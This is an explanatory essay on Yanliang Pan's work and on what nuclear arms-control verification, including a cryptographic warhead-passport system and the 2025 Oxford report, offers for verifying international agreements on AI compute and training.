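# Yanliang Pan on nuclear precedent and the verification of international AI agreements

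## Yanliang Pan's work and the basics of arms-control verification

Yanliang Pan is a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. He works on the governance of nuclear technology and, more recently, of artificial intelligence. If states agree to limit what they do with AI, each will need a way to assess whether the others are complying. Specialists call this verification. States have decades of experience verifying nuclear agreements, and three publications that Pan wrote or co-wrote draw on that experience in different ways.

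### Pan's career and publications

Pan worked on the nuclear industry before he worked on AI. According to his profile at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, he studied Eurasian, Russian and East European affairs at Georgetown University and then took a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies at the Middlebury Institute. He has researched the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries, the security of nuclear supply, and the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel. He does not appear to have changed jobs during 2026. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) gave him the same title in its March-April issue, and the Center's list of his work, *Yanliang Pan Articles*, showed no new job in late November.

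He also coordinates the Center's engagement with Chinese counterparts on nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Center's Chinese contacts led to a meeting of non-government experts from the US and China in Vienna in December 2025, which the Center helped the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) organize. The chair's summary, GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025), does not name Pan but records a view close to his own, that cooperation is most likely on technical matters and on preventing incidents.

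"Partners in Rivalry" (2026) traces the history behind that view. The report, on US-Chinese cooperation in nuclear science, energy and governance, is by Pan and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, with a contribution from William Potter. In a separate essay on the same history, Pan argues that technical cooperation served both countries. China gained reactor technology, safety rules and export controls, while the United States gained a market for its reactors, China's participation in the nonproliferation system, and access to Chinese weapons sites. He grants that theft and military diversion were real concerns and that they helped bring about the heavy US restrictions of 2018. Hecker reaches a similar judgment about weapons science in a companion history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), where he rejects the common American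 belief that China's weapons program succeeded mainly by imitation and theft.

Pan's writing on AI covers two subjects that are easy to confuse. The first is the use of AI to check nuclear commitments. His article "Next-Generation OSINT" in *The Nonproliferation Review* examines how machine learning is changing open-source monitoring, the tracking of nuclear and missile programs from information that anyone can lawfully obtain. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) gives further examples, including a model that two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, have been developing for reprocessing plants, where operators separate plutonium from spent fuel. The model looks for anomalies in a plant's process data so that it can alert international inspectors to a possible diversion.

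The other subject is checking commitments about AI itself, such as a promise not to train a certain kind of model. Progress on the first subject does little for the second. For example, an inspector can't use software that spots missing plutonium to find out what computations a data center ran last month. Nuclear experience is relevant to AI agreements for its methods and politics, which are the focus below.

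The Center has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it gathered more than 100 experts from universities, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss how AI affects nuclear and biological dangers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). The Center's list of Pan's work includes the principles that came out of this "Asilomar process".

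### Three texts and their authors

The earliest of the three texts is *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, by Pomper, Moon and colleagues, published on December 16, 2024, under a contract with the US State Department. It describes a way to track nuclear warheads. Pan is listed last of its seven authors. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US side in the New START negotiations, counts him among the younger cryptographic and nuclear experts who contributed to the project's technical success. Her description places him on the technical side of the work but does not attribute any particular argument to him.

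*Unleashing AI for Peace* followed in April 2025. Pan is the first of its two authors. The other, Daihan Cheng, was then a master's student at the Middlebury Institute. On July 3, 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Its 27 authors are listed in roughly descending order of contribution, and Pan is eighth. Each contributed ideas or writing, and they state that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

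A claim in the warhead paper or the Oxford report therefore belongs to its authors jointly, and nobody can safely quote it as Pan's opinion. The article with Cheng comes closest to stating his own position, though it too is shared. This matters because the texts reach different conclusions. Pan and Cheng call the nuclear verification model "no longer sufficient" for the risk that terrorists or other nonstate groups will misuse cheap, freely available AI models, and they would tax that risk. Three months later the Oxford report concluded that states could verify many agreements about AI. Since the article deals mainly with nonstate groups and the report with promises between governments, Pan could consistently hold both views, and the later publication is no evidence that he had changed his mind.

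### What verification is for

Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification, taken from a United Nations handbook. It detects violations so that the other parties can respond. It deters violations, because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It also lets a state prove, openly and repeatedly, that it is keeping its word. People outside the field tend to overlook this last purpose, but it explains why a government might want inspectors on its own soil. Without them, a rival may assume the worst and arm accordingly.

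The Oxford authors connect these purposes to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat. Suppose two states face this choice over and over. In each round both earn 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheater earns 5 and its victim nothing. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round, and suppose that a state which discovers cheating stops complying for good. A cheater who escapes notice for *k* rounds then earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after them. Complying pays at least as well when

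3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + 1·δᵏ, which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½.

Sustaining cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5 if discovering a violation takes one round, and at least 0.93 if it takes ten. Slow detection can therefore make an agreement unsustainable even if both sides would prefer to have it and every violation is eventually discovered. Nuclear inspectors face a version of this constraint. How often they need to check depends in part on a country's "breakout time", roughly the time it would need to build a weapon once it decided to.

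No verification system catches every violation. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988, while arguing that the treaty before him could be verified well enough. How much verification a treaty needs depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do. Harack and colleagues point out that governments held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had solved its verification problem. Governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

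### Watching from outside and inspecting from within

In arms-control verification, the Prover is the state that shows it is complying, and the Verifier is the state or institution that checks. Satellites and other tools that a state uses to watch others without their cooperation are called national technical means. According to Harack and colleagues, every nuclear arms-control agreement before 1987 depended on such unilateral methods. They work well for large objects that are hard to hide. A Prover can also make them more effective. For example, the trade site I-Connect007 describes how the United States complied with the START treaty by cutting the wings off B-52 bombers and leaving the aircraft in the Arizona desert, where Russia could see them.

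A satellite cannot see what is inside a closed container, however. For that the Verifier needs on-site inspection, a visit by its inspectors to the Prover's facilities under agreed rules. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow built up most of the experience:

- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian missile that violated it.
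- The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range nuclear forces, with a verification protocol of some 500 pages.
- New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits on those forces. The two presidents extended it in 2021 until February 2026.

A state can easily show what it has, but showing that it has hidden nothing is much harder, because the Verifier would have to look everywhere. Treaties therefore require each side to declare what it holds and where. Inspectors check the declaration at the listed sites, while national technical means, such as satellites, are used to search for anything left out.

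All three treaties were bilateral and reciprocal, so each state was both Prover and Verifier and had to accept any procedure it wanted to impose on the other. Gottemoeller stresses in her foreword to the warhead paper by Pomper and colleagues that the US Air Force and Navy will also have to endure any intrusive technique used at Russian bases. The treaties concentrated on missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, and left the warheads themselves largely out of direct view.

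The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, uses measures called safeguards to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. Here the Verifier is an international institution with no arsenal of its own to open in return, and it monitors uranium and plutonium in civil plants. Inspectors review surveillance footage, examine records and can interview staff. A state accepts safeguards to gain access to nuclear trade, rather than to secure an equal limit on a rival as in a bilateral treaty. Suppliers trade with it because safeguards give them some assurance that their exports will not end up in a bomb. China's case shows how strong that inducement can be. Pan recounts that Beijing, which had once exported nuclear goods outside the safeguards system, joined the IAEA in 1984 as it sought civil nuclear commerce with the United States. It later placed some of its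 own activities under voluntary safeguards.

People who propose nuclear verification as a model for AI may mean either arrangement. A pact between two rival powers to limit military AI would be more like START, while a system in which countries accept data center inspections in return for advanced chips would be more like safeguards.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

An inspector might visit a missile base to confirm that it holds the ten missiles its government declared. She counts ten, but on the way in she also notices where the guards stand, which road the launch vehicles use, how thick the doors are, and that two of the trucks are under repair. These details are irrelevant to the treaty but would interest someone planning an attack, so the base commander would rather keep her out despite having broken no rule.

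Information that proves compliance may also expose a state's secrets or weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. A refusal to admit inspectors therefore does not by itself show that a state is cheating. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would learn how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. A state may also refuse because it has exaggerated its strength and does not want inspectors to find out.

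Pan describes a visit that may have revealed more than its hosts intended, although it took place under a scientific exchange rather than a treaty. Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist, arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to tour nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Pan counts such access among the benefits of engagement, and it did benefit the United States, but a Chinese officer could see the same episode as a reason to refuse all visitors.

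The tradeoff is more severe when the exposed information is more sensitive and when more of it is irrelevant to the agreement. Revealing a secret does no further harm if the other side has already learned it from spies or satellites. Negotiators have mostly tried to limit exposure of the irrelevant information by restricting where inspectors may walk, covering sensitive equipment, and letting inspectors weigh an object or measure its outside instead of looking inside. Each of these steps protects the Prover but may leave the Verifier a little less sure about what it could not see.

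### Cryptographic commitments

Cryptography can also limit what the Verifier learns. Suppose Ana predicts the score of a football match on Friday and wants to prove it to Ben on Sunday, without revealing her prediction before then. She can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. On Friday she writes "2–1 to the home side, purple bicycle 8841" and runs the sentence through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. She sends Ben only the string. On Sunday she sends him the sentence, and he runs it through the same function and checks that the result matches the string he received on Friday.

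The method works because Ben cannot work backward from the string to the sentence, and Ana cannot find a different sentence that produces the same string, so she cannot change her prediction after the match. The sentence includes the purple bicycle because, without some random words, Ben could run every likely score through the function on Friday night and see which one produces the string.

A state could commit in this way to its records about missiles, warheads or computations, and open only those that the Verifier picks. Harack and colleagues value this feature highly because the Verifier can gain confidence in a large body of data by seeing a small part of it. If a Prover had falsified 5 percent of its records and the Verifier chose 60 at random to check against the facts, the Verifier would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, while the rest of the records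 stayed secret.

Checking the record against the facts is the difficult part. A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the Prover committed to it, but a government can commit to a false record and later reveal it unchanged. Somebody or something still has to connect the record to the physical object it describes.

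## Tracking nuclear warheads without revealing their secrets

Nuclear warheads are hard for outsiders to count. One fits in a truck, satellites cannot identify it, and its owner will not let foreigners examine it closely. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper and colleagues propose tracking each warhead through its records. Cryptographic commitments would keep most of those records secret, and sensors on trucks, cranes and gates would help check whether they were accurate. The paper makes no proposals for AI agreements.

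### Why past treaties left warheads out

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, but it counted them through the missiles and bombers that carried them. It did not cover warheads for shorter-range weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry 2025), a technical companion co-written with Daniil Zhukov, cites a US government estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these warheads. Many launchers for such warheads can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers reveals little about the number of warheads.

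Inspectors could in principle point radiation detectors at warheads or attach tags to them. According to Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, William Moon, the project's technical leader, rejected both. He considered radiation detection too expensive and intrusive, while tags raised safety problems and might expose details of a warhead's design. Russian specialists had strongly opposed attaching anything to a warhead or its container in an earlier joint project.

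Both countries keep detailed records, however. The US database, DIAMONDS, and the Russian one, AICMS, track where warheads are and what crews do to them. American specialists know the Russian system well because they helped develop it under Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US program that paid to secure Russian warheads until 2013. The two sides exchanged some logistical data in those years. Neither would hand over everything, since a full maintenance history could show how long its warheads last and how reliable they are.

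### The warhead passport and the data challenge

The proposed system would turn these records into a "passport" for each warhead. Crews would add an entry whenever they moved, serviced or dismantled the warhead, recording the time, place, status, components, operation and escort.

In the paper's fictional sample, one entry dates from 2:06 on January 8, 2023. The warhead is at a central storage site, escort 11 is responsible for it, and its status has just changed to "scheduled for dismantlement". Suppose the host, the country that owns the warhead, has to account for this entry to an observer:

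1. The host adds some random characters to the entry and runs it through a hash function. In the sample, the resulting string is "b1s5oe25am".
2. The host sends the observer the string, and the observer stores it.
3. Months later the observer challenges that string. Perhaps its satellites photographed a convoy leaving the site in early February.
4. The host reveals the entry, along with the cryptographic proof needed to check it.
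5. The observer recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored string. If the host has changed so much as the escort's number since January, the two will differ.

The observer can then ask about later entries. In the sample, the warhead passes through a rail transfer point on February 3 and reaches a disassembly plant two days later. Moon compared the process to the board game Battleship, in which both hits and misses help a player locate the enemy's ships. The observer does not have to explain what prompted a question, so it can test the host's answers against secret intelligence without revealing it.

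Perry describes a version in which the host can open part of an entry, such as the location and operation, while keeping the rest sealed. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break every later link. Opening the link between two entries shows that they belong to the same warhead, which can reveal more than the host intended. If the United States opens an entry for maintenance at its Pantex plant in Texas, Russia can infer that the warhead was already there when the previous entry was made, because the rules would have required a separate entry for a journey.

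Washington and Moscow also distrust each other's cryptographic standards, so the prototype runs every record through both an American and a Russian hash function and joins the results. A cheater would have to defeat both functions to substitute a false entry later.

All of the data would be historical, because an enemy could use current locations to target warheads on the road. Pomper and colleagues assume a delay of at least 30 days, based on the delay Russia accepted for shipment data under Cooperative Threat Reduction. The delay protects the host, but a violation could go unnoticed for at least a month. The system would give little warning that a country was preparing to use its weapons, although a sudden halt in notifications would be alarming.

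### Checking hidden records against the rules

Data challenges open only a few entries, so the team built a tool that uses zk-SNARKs to check the ones that stay sealed. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly on data the checker never sees.

Here the computation tests whether an entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, entries must be in chronological order, journeys must take a plausible amount of time, and dismantlement must happen at a designated plant. The two governments agree on the rules in advance and turn them into a program. Whenever the host commits to an entry, its computers run the program on that entry and the one before it, then produce a proof. The observer checks the proof and learns only that the entry passed.

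In Perry's example, the rules allow 72 to 80 hours for a rail journey from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, but a blizzard delays the train by a day. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals its explanation. The United States can accept this or take the matter to a joint commission.

In the prototype, a cloud server took about 37 minutes to prepare and generate each proof, and less than 25 milliseconds to check one. A treaty with 10,000 updates a day would need about 260 such servers running around the clock, which any nuclear power could afford.

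A zk-SNARK cannot prove that an entry is true, however, so an invented journey will pass if it takes the right number of hours. Perry argues that both governments have strong reasons to keep their databases accurate, because errors could lead to a lost or stolen warhead and foreign intelligence might notice a discrepancy. These are good reasons to keep accurate private records, but a government that intended to cheat might show its rival a different set.

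### The 2022 demonstration

The James Martin Center demonstrated the tracking system on December 13, 2022, to 25 people from the White House, government departments, national laboratories and other organizations. According to Brown, the team had invented 50 realistic passports for American and Russian warheads. It checked them against several dozen rules with its zk-SNARK tool and prepared 50 data challenges.

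The event showed that the method worked on made-up records. Nobody had yet tried to defeat it in a "red team" exercise, which Moon said would be necessary. The team also had not discussed the cryptography with Russians. Its only Russian contact at the time was through the Russian Academy of Sciences.

Audience members asked about warheads that a country never declared. Moon acknowledged that the system tracked only declared warheads and was not a complete verification system. He thought a country would find it difficult to run a secret inventory alongside the official one, but said that preventing cheating altogether would take additional measures.

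### The closed system

The 2024 paper proposes those additional measures, starting from the premise that warheads exist in a "closed system". They stay at a limited number of guarded sites, travel between them on approved routes, and depend on specially certified cranes, forklifts, trucks and railcars. The countries would declare these sites, routes and equipment. It would then be a violation for a warhead, or declared equipment such as a forklift, to be anywhere else.

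START used the same principle for mobile missiles, which are also hard to find once they leave their bases. With certain exceptions, the treaty allowed these missiles and their launchers only at designated facilities or in transit between them. A missile stayed in the accounts from when it left the factory until it went for elimination. A warhead would similarly stay in the accounts from when its maker handed it to the military until the military returned it for disassembly.

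The analogy is imperfect because a mobile missile is far larger than a warhead and easier for satellites to spot. Pomper and colleagues therefore want sensors throughout the closed system, attached to equipment and gates rather than to the warheads. When a crew moved a warhead from a truck to a train, sensors would record the truck's route, when its doors opened, how the forklift moved and when the railcar was loaded. These records would all have to match the passport entry. The zk-SNARK tool could compare them without revealing them, and a cheater would have to falsify several sets of data consistently.

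The sensors would store their data rather than transmit it. Inspectors would collect the data later, or the host would commit to it and reveal parts of it when challenged. The authors point to a commercial route recorder that costs about $50, which would put the basic cost for 2,000 trucks at around $100,000. That excludes modifying the vehicles and making the devices tamper-resistant. The authors found no US arms-control program doing the necessary development work.

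They conclude that such a design can provide high confidence without being highly intrusive or demanding much on-site access. Their analysis of cheating makes this harder to accept. It assumes that both countries would stop all warhead movements for a time while joint teams installed sensors and inspected declared sites. The 2022 demonstration identified 55 such sites in Russia and 15 in the United States, which they treat as minimums. Inspectors could also visit suspicious places outside the system. To find undeclared warheads hidden among declared ones, inspectors might need detectors that can count warheads, which the paper ranks among the more intrusive options. This design requires less of a tradeoff between transparency and security than examining the warheads themselves, but much of the promised confidence still depends on access that both militaries may resist.

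### The odds of catching a cheater

The authors' standard is a high probability of detecting a *significant* violation, not every violation. They say the US has taken this approach since the 1970s. They argue that hiding one or two warheads would hardly matter at current stockpile sizes, and that hiding many would mean risking detection repeatedly.

If *X* is the chance of catching a single covert transfer and *Y* is the number of transfers, the chance of catching at least one is

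P = 1 − (1 − X)^Y.

The term (1 − *X*)^*Y* is the chance that every transfer goes undetected. If *X* is 5 percent, the chance of discovery passes 50 percent at the 14th transfer and reaches 85 percent at about the 37th. A cautious government might stop much sooner, since the risk exceeds 10 percent by the third transfer.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, applied the same arithmetic to data challenges. If a host has faked 10 percent of its data, 20 challenges will find at least one fake 88 percent of the time.

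Hellman's result depends on the observer recognizing a fake, which requires outside evidence such as a satellite photograph or sensor record. The sample also omits any warhead without a passport.

The formula for covert transfers has a weaker basis. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, and the authors concede that a cheater would probably not know the true figure. They think this would make a cheater more cautious, but the inspecting country would not know the true figure either, so it could not tell how much protection it had. They also concede that a skilled cheater could lower the chance of detection through sophisticated planning, including the use of AI.

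The formula also assumes that each transfer has the same, independent chance of detection, but a cheater would probably repeat a method that had worked. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the method is undetectable, and that if it is detectable, each transfer has a 10 percent chance of discovery. The first transfer still carries an average risk of 5 percent, but the chance of discovery over 14 transfers is 39 percent instead of 51 percent, and it cannot rise above 50 percent however many transfers follow.

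Dependence between attempts can also help the observer. Pomper and colleagues recommend that a country that discovers one violation use what it learned to search past data for others. The commitments would help with this search because the cheater could not rewrite its old entries.

Whether 14 hidden warheads would be significant depends on how many each side is allowed. The United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so 14 would add less than 0.3 percent. Under a limit of 100, they would add 14 percent. The same system could therefore be adequate for a freeze at today's levels but not for deep cuts.

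### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington declined, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

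The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New START's expiry removed a treaty that a successor could have built on, and it also left a gap in the design. The authors had not directly addressed warheads on deployed strategic missiles and bombers because New START already had procedures for those. They thought their measures could be extended to these warheads, and a new agreement would now have to do that or revive the treaty's procedures.

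President Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which has just over 600 warheads and, as AP notes, less reason to accept limits. The design would also need more work before it suited China. American personnel visited almost all of Russia's warhead storage sites under Cooperative Threat Reduction. The authors believe that China also runs a closed system, but their evidence is much thinner and includes technical exchanges about a nuclear security training center.

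Pomper and colleagues suggest starting with technical talks, or with data on a single site or type of warhead, before any agreement on limits. They estimate that all the preparatory steps would take at least one to two years and perhaps three. Even if talks began at once, the complete system would probably not operate before 2028.

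## The 2025 Oxford report: what nuclear precedent offers AI agreements

The warhead paper deals with a single kind of object. Harack and colleagues take on a wider question: which promises about AI could governments verify, and how? They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that:

- developers can train a large model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot limit themselves to the giant ones;
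- better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

If any of these assumptions proves false, verification becomes easier and the proposed methods should still work. The report's political assumptions are less pessimistic, since its forecasts depend on governments wanting verification enough to build it.

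| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge, such as information about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share resources, such as chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
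| Regulate data-center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is easy to verify because states would work through a joint institution and could see what it did with their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled two industries essential to making weapons after the Second World War.

Rules on data-center computations, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, are much harder to check. Most of the report is about how to make them verifiable. Weapons remain difficult to check even after five years, because nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it. The weapon's owner could also load different software after the inspectors left.

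The authors focus on chips because the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the machines that print their circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of these chips.

### From satellites to inspectors

Watching from outside was enough to verify nuclear limits before the INF Treaty, but it reveals much less about AI. Satellite photographs show the size of a data center, which gives a rough idea of how much hardware it holds. But the same chips might train a military model one day and recommend films the next, and the building would look the same. Even detailed power readings from inside a data center do not yet reliably show what its chips are doing.

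Spies might find out more, but a government that uses secret intelligence to accuse a rival may expose its source. Harack and colleagues therefore give outside observation a supporting role. For example, information about the electricity grid could be used to look for undeclared data centers.

The INF Treaty added inspectors. Negotiators spent years working out rules that both militaries could accept, and nuclear inspections have since relied on methods such as shrouding equipment and measuring objects from the outside. The authors argue that states that could tolerate inspectors at missile sites should be able to tolerate them at data centers. An inspector there would see the racks, cables and building layout she came to check, but not the secrets inside the chips. This argument is persuasive as long as the data center does not share a site with sensitive military equipment, and the authors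 advise against putting the two together.

Data centers are harder to inspect in other ways. A small transmitter that sends data out is easier to hide in a building than a missile. There are also far more chips than missiles. Nvidia shipped an estimated 3.76 million data-center chips in 2023 alone, and inspectors could not keep rechecking them all. They might instead check each data center thoroughly at the start, then return when repairs are made, at random, and when the Verifier requests a visit.

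The INF Treaty also depended on equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Engineers had begun developing such equipment years before the treaty was signed. Verification technology for AI agreements may need a similar head start, so governments that wait for a treaty before funding it may be unable to verify the treaty.

### Declarations, finite stocks and breakout time

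Harack and colleagues would start with declarations, as nuclear treaties do, and have countries declare their chips. A registry could record each chip's identity and owner. Since a country has a limited number of chips, each chip it accounts for leaves less computing power for a secret project.

Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and the Verifier can account for 950,000 of them. A banned training run would take 100,000 chips 90 days, so the 50,000 missing chips would need 180 days. If the Verifier could account for 990,000, the remaining 10,000 would need 900 days.

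This is the AI equivalent of breakout time, and it would likewise determine how often inspections are needed. An annual inspection would be too late to stop the 180-day run but could interrupt the 900-day one. Better algorithms complicate the schedule. If they halved the computation needed, the 180-day run would take 90 days with the same number of hidden chips. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this from year to year.

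The calculation also fails if a country makes chips in secret. The authors argue that money and engineers committed to known factories can't be used for hidden ones, so a Verifier could still make a rough estimate, though this is weaker evidence than a complete count.

### Trade and the limits of certainty

Safeguards made civil nuclear trade possible, and AI suppliers could make a similar bargain. A country with few data centers might accept checks in return for chips, finished models or remote access to computing power. Suppliers also have reason to want common safety rules, because one disaster could damage the whole industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt the prospects of nuclear power.

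Buyers need assurances as well. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, Pakistan worried that the Americans could use it to disable the weapons. A country that imports AI chips might fear a hidden off switch, and one that relies on a foreign AI service might fear losing access in a political dispute.

None of this would make verification complete, but nuclear treaties managed without complete verification. The INF Treaty came relatively close to it through years of negotiation and a tight focus on one class of missile. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. They give no general answer to whether the other 20 percent matters.

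How much a gap in verification matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The gap might be harmless if a banned training run needed half of a country's chips. It would be serious if the agreement banned using an existing model to design a biological weapon, which might take very little computing power. The authors also expect governments to demand considerable certainty because AI could be so strategically important. Negotiators can therefore learn from the nuclear precedent that imperfect verification can be good enough, but not how much imperfection an AI agreement could survive.

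### How to check a secret computation

Nuclear inspectors never needed to check a computation without seeing it. Harack and colleagues call the ideal solution "verifiable confidential computing," which would let an operator keep its work entirely secret and later prove exactly what it had done. No known system achieves this, so they propose to approximate it with cryptographic commitments and a neutral, mutually verified data center that the parties would build and secure together, preferably in a third country.

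There are two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses chips with confidential computing, a feature that hides code and data even from the person operating the machine. A secret key inside the chip helps prove which code it is running. Nvidia already sells such chips, but its Hopper generation was not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A government also cannot confirm that an advanced chip is free of hidden flaws without destroying it, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers.

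The second method puts special hardware on the network connections between groups of chips. This hardware would save a full copy of the traffic for the Prover and send the Verifier only commitments to it. It might use older, simpler components that both sides could inspect or manufacture together, and the AI chips would not have to be trustworthy. The authors think engineers might build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. Using both methods would force a cheater to defeat two separate systems.

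### Following one training run

Suppose a treaty limits how much computation a training run can use and bans training data about making chemical weapons. A state wants to show that its new model complies:

1. Inspectors from both sides check the Prover's data center and its connections to the outside world. They install sensors to detect tampering.
2. The Prover prepares a training plan containing the data, the code, the settings and the model's starting values. It commits to the plan.
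3. Training begins, and the hardware sends the Verifier a stream of commitments. The Prover keeps the full record, including copies of the partly trained model.
4. The Prover sends this record, encrypted, to the neutral data center. Computers there check that it matches the commitments.
5. The Verifier supplies its own secret tests. These search the data for banned material, add up the computation and examine the finished model. The computers can also repeat parts of the training to confirm that the plan really produced this model.
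6. Both sides learn the results, and the neutral data center deletes the sensitive data.

The Verifier keeps its tests secret because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and because a test for weapons knowledge may itself contain some of that knowledge.

If the checks happen only after training, a banned model will already exist when the Verifier discovers it. The parties could prevent this by having the neutral data center approve the plan first and issue a license that unlocks the chips. Human experts could examine unclear cases, but they would remember what they saw. The Oxford report discusses isolating them for years afterward but describes this as probably unworkable in most situations.

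The scheme has more basic weaknesses. Small hardware differences can make an honest repeat of a training run give slightly different results, which makes fraud harder to recognize. The scheme also cannot by itself verify a model that uses the internet or other outside tools, as many models now do. Most importantly, nobody has publicly shown how to secure the neutral data center against the most capable governments. Harack and colleagues say much of the future of AI verification depends on whether such a data center can be built.

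### A comparison with the warhead passport

The scheme uses the same cryptographic tool as the warhead passport, though the comparison is not Pan's own.

AI agreements are harder to verify than nuclear ones. A warhead found outside its closed system is evidence of a violation, but chips are commercial products that companies buy by the million for many purposes. Even a chip that is where its owner declared it can be used for something forbidden.

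In one respect, though, AI training is easier to verify. A training record consists of the data and instructions that produced the model, so computers can rerun part of the training to check the record, whereas they cannot repeat a physical event described in a passport entry, such as a train journey.

The AI scheme also depends more heavily on trusted hardware. The warhead team could use zk-SNARKs because it needed to prove only simple facts about short records. Harack and colleagues consider such proofs too demanding to use at scale for AI.

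### The dual-use objection

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe challenge the whole approach in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*. Agreements about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes, are difficult to check. If a military computation looks like a civilian one, the Verifier must examine it closely to tell the difference. If the technology runs both businesses and weapons, that examination may expose secrets from both, so a state could reasonably prefer no agreement. Harack and colleagues cite the article among earlier work that judged AI verification politically infeasible.

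They reply that this work did not consider privacy-preserving technology. In their scheme, software can examine every detail of a computation while the Verifier learns only whether it passed. If the hardware is secure, checking a computation more closely need not reveal more about it.

This is a good answer for commercial data centers but less convincing for military ones, whose locations may be secret. For those, the Oxford report suggests installing chips in a shipping container, having both sides inspect it, and then letting the military move it to an undisclosed place, from which it would keep reporting. The report calls the idea speculative and notes that a Verifier could locate the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and checking when the container's sensors reacted.

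Technology also cannot make governments want an agreement. The authors admit that Cold War treaties only somewhat restrained nuclear arsenals, and that governments accepted limits on chemical and biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones. On a pessimistic reading, they write, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. They hope today's world is different enough for new kinds of agreement to succeed, but offer little evidence for this. The nuclear record is more useful for working out how to verify an agreement governments want than for predicting whether they will want one.

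### What existed by 2026

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration of some of the technology by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They showed how organizations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data from more than one of them without revealing that data. Harack thinks this approach could already work at scale for commercial models and other material of low or medium sensitivity.

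However, the organizations in the demonstration were cooperating, and Harack warns against assuming that current confidential computing could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He describes the neutral data center as something still to be built. He estimates that a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, which is about what the Oxford report had predicted nine months earlier.

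The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns advanced AI could kill everyone, takes a similar view of the hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, published in March 2026, inspections modeled on START could begin almost immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Remote checks are less dependable, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key to fake the chip's location.

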